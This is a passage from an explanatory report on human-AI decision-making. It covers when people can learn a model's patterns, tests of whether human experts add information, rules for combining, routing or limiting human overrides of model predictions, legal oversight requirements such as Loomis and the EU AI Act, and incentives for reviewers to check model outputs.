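In the successes, the clearest common feature was how few things people had to attend to. They did well with one cue for detecting lies and three rules for stories, and badly with six guidelines they had to remember. The cue also has to be something a person can perceive. Anyone can judge roughly how detailed a story is, and a pathologist can see tumour touching fat. Chess ideas are harder to see, but grandmasters have spent their lives learning to recognise them, so the same puzzles would probably teach a beginner nothing.

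Feedback was a less consistent part of the successes than research on cue learning would suggest. The grandmasters saw the right move for every practice puzzle, but the people who rated detail needed no practice, and participants in the hotel tutorials learned the true answers to ten examples without improving much. Ten examples are very few, though, compared with the hundred or more trials in a typical experiment on cue learning. Feedback probably matters most when people have to discover a pattern or give up a false belief, and less when they are given a rule they already find reasonable.

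Having a plausible reason for a pattern seems to help in two ways. It makes the pattern easier to remember, which is why the students invented reasons for the words in hotel reviews. It can also help people see where the pattern will fail. For instance, someone who knows why "Chicago" suggests a fake review might not rely on the word when judging reviews of hotels in other cities. But a reason is not always necessary, since pathologists can use the tumour-adipose feature without an agreed one. None of these studies varied the ingredients separately, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

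By these standards, the link between violent charges and compliance should be fairly easy to teach. It involves one familiar cue, a table of past outcomes can demonstrate it, and there are plausible reasons for it. An experimenter could teach it to some participants and then check whether they override fewer of the model's correct predictions about defendants charged with violence. But overall accuracy might improve only slightly, because people already agreed with the model about most defendants.

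Teaching can also reduce what a person adds to a team, because someone who has learned only the model's patterns will tend to share its mistakes. For people to override the model correctly, teaching would have to include cases where the patterns fail, or let people use evidence the model does not have.

### Patterns spread over many small weights

Some patterns may be unteachable because no small part of them is worth much. Suppose that a model uses 801 independent cues, each of which points to the right answer only 52% of the time, and goes with the majority. The table shows how accurate someone would be after learning some of these cues perfectly:

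| Number of cues used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 801 | 87% |

The full model is about as accurate as the one for hotel reviews, but a person who masters 11 of its cues does little better than chance. A tutorial on those cues could be accurate and still be nearly useless. Practice would not help much either, because a person could not reasonably study enough examples to tell a cue that is right 52% of the time from chance.

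Real models are seldom this extreme. Some words in the hotel model have much larger weights than others, which is why ten coloured words were enough to help. Cues are also rarely independent, which can make a pattern easier to teach. Someone who learns to look for physical description in a hotel review can use the weights of "floor", "bathroom" and many other words at once without knowing any of those weights. Similarly, the tumour-adipose feature lets people use information from a very large number of pixels at once.

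Whether a pattern can be taught depends more on whether many of the model's weights share a cause that people can notice than on how many weights it has. When they share one, a sentence or a few good examples may capture much of what the model has learned. Otherwise, any summary short enough to remember will lose most of the model's accuracy, and people can benefit from that accuracy only by letting the model do the calculation.

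## Dividing the decision between person and model

If people cannot learn a model's patterns, the institution using the model can still change who decides what. In most experiments on human-AI decisions, people see the model's answer and may reject it for any reason. This lets them use knowledge the model lacks, but also act on mistaken beliefs. Other arrangements are designed to keep the knowledge and filter out the mistakes. They are worthwhile only if people have useful knowledge that the model lacks.

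### Testing whether people add information

A doctor may learn something important by talking to a patient and still predict worse than a model overall, because the doctor weighs the other facts badly. Comparing their overall accuracy therefore can't show whether the doctor has useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this that compares patients for whom the model has the same data.

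The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates such patients on nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in two. The doctors were evidently using other useful information, possibly whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

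Yet the score did about as well as the doctors. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%, and would have filled fewer beds.

The test can show that people know something extra, but not that this knowledge is very useful. In the other 956 pairs, a swap made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Some of the apparent knowledge may also be circular, because an urgent procedure in hospital counted as needing care, and patients could more easily get one if a doctor had admitted them. Alur and colleagues think this is a minor problem, because a different specialist usually chose the procedure, and discharged patients who had to come back also counted as needing care.

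If people add nothing to the model's predictions, letting them override it freely can only lower accuracy, because their overrides will be no better than random. Alur and colleagues suggest that institutions in this position might automate the prediction or restrict overrides, but they warn against treating the test as a recommendation to automate. The test can also miss real knowledge when the sample is small. With only 100 pairs of patients, the doctors' advantage was not statistically significant.

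Even people who have useful information to add may not improve on the model by overruling it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the test to groups of cases that none of a set of models can tell apart. They compared three radiologists with eight models at spotting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better than the models overall. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight models predicted a collapse, the radiologists could partly separate the real cases from the false alarms.

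The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. If each radiologist had overruled the models on these patients, the results would have been:

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected | Real cases missed | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 42 | 17 of 106 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 of 42 | 29 of 106 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 of 42 | 7 of 106 | +1 |

The radiologists' judgments contained information that the models lacked, but letting the radiologists override the models would have gained almost nothing. The comparison probably favored the radiologists, because the correct answer was defined as the majority vote of five other radiologists.

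Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a source of information could add at best:

added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

D is the set of decisions someone already makes, V is the new information, and R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information in the brackets. If D is the model's predictions and V is people's judgments, the result is the most that people could add to the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues estimate R by training another model on past cases.

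In data on detecting deepfake videos, the model's predictions held about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions held about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions held only about 30%, so they were leaving much of the model's information unused.

The same measure can help developers choose a model. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices with one of two models that were about equally accurate. One model used two cues that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them, while the other used only cues people understood. The first model lowered people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, so the extra information made little difference by itself. When the display also marked where the first model had information that people lacked, the reduction grew to 6.9 points.

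### Combining the two judgments by rule

A person's judgment can be informative without being reliable enough to overturn a model's prediction. A formula can give that judgment a suitable weight if the person records it before seeing the prediction. Otherwise, the judgment will partly reflect the prediction.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that uses the person's track record. For each possible answer y, it multiplies the model's probability by the chance that the person would give their judgment h if y were true:

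P(y | model and person) ∝ P(y | model) × P(h | y)

In an invented example, a model gives a defendant a 70% chance of violating, but an official predicts compliance. In the past, the official has predicted compliance for 60% of the defendants who complied and 40% of those who violated. Weighting the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for violation and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for compliance, so the combined chance of violation is 0.28/0.46, or 61%. The official's disagreement lowers the estimate, but violation is still more likely than compliance. If the model's estimate had been 55%, the same disagreement would have lowered it to 45%, making compliance more likely.

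The formula assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes. This was not true when people judged older defendants. They seem to have relied on criminal records much as the model did, so the formula would count those records twice. A second model can learn better weights from past cases that include both judgments and the outcome. Peng and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a benefit without either such data or independent judgments.

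*Beyond AI advice* tests a simpler rule that needs no past data. A person and an AI system decide separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The AI's answer is overruled only when two people independently decide against it. The researchers used more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets to work out how the rule would have performed. In every dataset, it did better than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

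The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, but the second person independently chose it 71% of the time. The rule was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. People with advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person chose that answer only 47% of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

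This approach requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The results also come from recombining old data. In a real workplace, people might take less care if they know that someone else will settle disagreements.

Doing better than advice is also easier than doing better than the model alone. If everyone's mistakes are independent and each person has accuracy h, it follows from the researchers' formula that the rule beats a model with accuracy a only if:

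a/(1 − a) < (h/(1 − h))²

People who are right 80% of the time could improve on any model that is up to 94% accurate. For people who are right 60% of the time, that limit falls to 69%, and at 51% it falls to 52%. On the hotel reviews, where people are right 51% of the time and the model 87%, the rule would reach only about 69%. Participants who saw the model's label did better than the rule in three versions of that experiment.

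Shared mistakes narrow the range further. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people's decisions closely match one another's and the machine's, the rule cannot beat both the machine and a majority vote of three people. Combining judgments can also fail with strong language models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts about business ventures and found that no pairing of a person with a language model did better than the best model alone.

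### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

A person does not have to judge every case. In learning to defer, developers train a program, often called a router, on past cases for which they have the person's decision, the model's label and the true outcome. It sends a new case to the person if

P(person right | case) > P(model right | case)

and leaves it to the model otherwise. Developers can add a margin to allow for the cost of the person's time.

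In an invented example, a model is right in 90% of 800 routine cases and 60% of 200 unusual ones, while a person is right in 70% of both. The model alone gets 840 cases right and the person alone gets 700. Sending only the unusual cases to the person gives 720 + 140 = 860, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases. But if 100 routine cases also go to the person by mistake, the total falls back to 840, no better than the model alone.

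Routing helps only if people do better than the model on some type of case, and there should be a reason to expect that they will. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, by Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, lists several possible reasons. People may have information that nobody recorded, understand causes as well as correlations, or learn from very few examples. The researchers criticize many experiments for removing these advantages by giving novices tasks that require expertise, or by showing people only what the model sees. Both criticisms apply to most of the experiments on recidivism.

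One crude way to divide the decisions is to give people the cases on which the model is unsure. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring similarly suggests automating decisions when the AI is confident and using people's time for harder cases. He and his collaborators studied hundreds of radiologists, who did about as well with an AI tool as without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them.

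But a model's confidence does not always show where people can help. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists had something to add about patients for whom all eight models agreed. A router that used agreement as a measure of confidence would not have sent those patients' cases to the radiologists. Handing a case to a person can also influence that person's decision, as it did for the clinicians who left more conditions untreated after a model deferred to them.

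People already route some decisions to themselves when they ignore a model for certain kinds of case. One physician might disregard a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. The model with the best average accuracy across all patients may then not be the best one for the patients for whom each physician uses it. Alur and colleagues prove that developers can build a single model that is close to the best for every such user, as long as fairly simple rules describe when each user ignores it. They have not tested this with practising physicians.

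The best division also changes as models improve. In Amin and colleagues' theory, if a person and a weak AI share a moderate amount of information, seeing the AI's prediction makes the person's decisions worse, so the prediction is better withheld until the AI improves. If they share most of their information, the best choice switches directly from letting the person decide alone to letting the AI decide alone as the AI improves. The theory assumes that people never learn to use the AI better, but an institution that sets up a router should still expect to retrain it.

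### Limiting overrides to stated grounds

The emergency doctors' advantage over the Glasgow-Blatchford score was that they could ask patients about things it left out. An institution can build its rule around such an advantage by letting the model's label stand unless the person records a relevant fact that is missing from the model's data. For instance, an official can override a prediction that a defendant will attend a hearing if the defendant will be in hospital that day.

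Suppose a model labels 1,000 cases and gets 700 right. In 100 of the 1,000 cases, the person knows an important fact that the model does not, and the model gets only 40 of these right. It gets 660 of the other 900 right.

When the person has an extra fact, they override 50 of the model's 60 wrong labels and 10 of its 40 right ones. When they have none, they override 25% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than picking out mistakes at random.

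| Cases | Model right | Mistakes corrected | Right labels spoiled | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with an extra fact | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| 900 without one | 660 | 60 | 132 | 588 |
| All 1,000, free overrides | 700 | 110 | 142 | 668 |
| All 1,000, limited overrides | 700 | 50 | 10 | 740 |

The team gets 668 cases right with free overrides, fewer than the model alone, and 740 with limited overrides. If the person would score below 740 unaided, the second result is complementary performance. The person's knowledge and skill are the same under both rules, so the improvement comes entirely from the 192 overrides the person can no longer make.

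The result depends on people using the rule honestly. Each override without an extra fact reduces the number of correct answers by an average of 0.375 (72/192). If people invented reasons for about 107 of the 192 excluded overrides, the gain of 40 cases would disappear. Someone therefore has to check that the recorded facts are real.

They also have to check that the facts matter. The weaker bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues wrongly treated the lack of a telephone number as a warning sign, and a rule that accepted any extra fact would have allowed that mistake. An institution could list the permitted grounds for overrides and remove any ground whose overrides are right less than half the time. In the example, 50 of the 60 overrides based on extra facts were right, so that ground would stay.

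Software may be able to help people find the facts. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read documents and pick out details that would improve on an existing recommendation. They tested it with 232 people, who always saw one group of raters' verdict on whether a chatbot conversation was toxic and had to predict the majority verdict of all raters. Participants were right 60.9% of the time when they also saw the extracted details, 49.8% with no further help, and 48.2% when they instead saw another model's direct prediction. The direct prediction was more informative than the details, but people apparently found the details easier to use. This was an emulation task, so the method might not help as much with predicting rearrests or blood oxygen.

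The drawback of limiting overrides is that nobody can list every good reason in advance. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. The institution could allow such overrides but record them separately, and after enough cases it would know whether to add this kind of reason to the list.

### Showing where the model is unreliable

More detail about how a model reached its answer seldom helps people find its mistakes. An institution could instead show how often the model has been right in similar cases, for example 58 times out of the last 100. Someone who gets 65% of such cases right on their own should then decide for themselves. If the model had been right 90 times out of 100, they should accept its answer unless they know something unusual about the case.

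The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. Narrow groups contain few past cases, so their error rates are unreliable. In a group of 50, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily appear anywhere from 57% to 83% accurate. Broad groups give more reliable error rates but hide differences that people need to know about. In court, the selective-labels problem makes error rates even harder to estimate.

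People may also react to an accuracy figure without considering what it means, as Lai and Tan's participants did when told that the model was 50% accurate. Showing people their own record on similar cases beside the model's might make the comparison easier to notice.

Flagging unfamiliar cases requires less data. Software can compare a new case with the training data and flag, for instance, a defendant younger than any in that data. But people may not do better than the model on such cases, and they did not with younger defendants. A flag is probably more useful as a reason to gather more information than as a reason to override the model.

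In the Wharton Human AI Research discussion with Moehring, operations researcher Gérard Cachon says knowing when to let AI do a task is a separate skill from checking or correcting its work. His example is a radiologist who knows which conditions an AI reads well. Learning this should be much easier than learning the model's patterns, because the radiologist has to remember only a few categories and how often the model fails in each.

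### When accuracy is not the only aim

An override that lowers accuracy can still be the right decision. A rule of admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been correct for 79% of the bleeding patients, compared with 55% for the doctors' decisions. But few people would prefer that rule, because it would have missed 27% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the doctors missed about 1%.

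The hospital can solve this particular problem by choosing a lower cutoff, without allowing free overrides. Other aims are harder to build in. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a hospital tool that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. Using cost this way contributed to worse decisions about Black patients. A doctor who overrode that tool might have given better care while making its predictions of cost less accurate. Judges may also depart from a risk score out of mercy.

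One solution is to record the prediction separately from the decision. A judge could change the predicted risk only on stated grounds but remain free to choose a lenient sentence. The institution could then measure the prediction's accuracy without counting mercy as an error.

*Beyond AI advice* notes that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way that an algorithm cannot. This is a reason to make someone responsible for the outcome, but not necessarily to let them change every prediction. A person can also be responsible for choosing the model, checking its errors and deciding when to stop using it.

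### What the law asks of the person

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made the tool kept its method secret. The court ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who considers a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

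The court also required reports containing the score to carry written warnings. These state, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants as too risky. Because the warnings are the same for every defendant, they give judges reasons to be cautious but don't help them tell which scores are wrong. The ruling also bars judges from letting the model decide sentences by default, even if that would make predictions of reoffending more accurate.

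The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

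These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits has applied since February 2025. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

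Article 14 would make it difficult to limit overrides strictly, because overseers must be able to disregard a label in any situation, not only on listed grounds. An institution could probably still require overseers to record their reasons and have the overrides reviewed afterwards. The Act comes closer to the two-person rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

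Routing faces a different legal obstacle. With some exceptions, EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. A court or bank that left its routine cases entirely to a model could therefore be breaking the law, even if the model made fewer mistakes than a person would. None of these laws requires the human overseer to improve the decisions.

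### Motivating people to check

An overseer with the right to reject a label also needs a reason to examine it. Cachon argues that this problem grows as AI improves, because a careful check becomes less likely to find an error, and that the price of motivating inspection can become "quite high".

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that checking a case takes effort worth 50 cents to the reviewer and always catches a mistake, and that the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the model's accuracy is a, a reviewer who accepts everything still earns the bonus with probability a. Checking raises that probability only by 1 − a, so it is worth the effort only if:

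bonus ≥ $0.50/(1 − a)

| Model's accuracy | Smallest bonus per case |
|---|---|
| 70% | $1.67 |
| 95% | $10 |
| 99% | $50 |

The employer would have to pay this bonus for every correct case, including the vast majority in which the model was right anyway. Paying only for mistakes that the reviewer catches would cost much less, an average of 50 cents a case. But someone would have to establish the true answer later, and until then reviewers would be tempted to report mistakes that were not there.

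An employer could also plant cases with deliberately wrong labels. If these made up 10% of the cases shown to reviewers of a 99% accurate model, nearly 11% of all labels would be wrong, and the smallest bonus would fall from $50 to about $4.60. The employer would already know the answers to the planted cases and could correct the labels before anyone acted on them. But the planted mistakes would have to resemble the model's real ones, or reviewers would learn to catch only the planted kind.

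Asking people to record their own judgment first stops them from simply accepting the label, although they can still guess. Cachon recommends making checks quicker and easier. If a check cost five cents instead of 50, the smallest bonus for a 99% accurate model would be $5. Limiting what people have to look for could also reduce the effort, since asking a patient about blood thinners takes less time than reconsidering the whole diagnosis.
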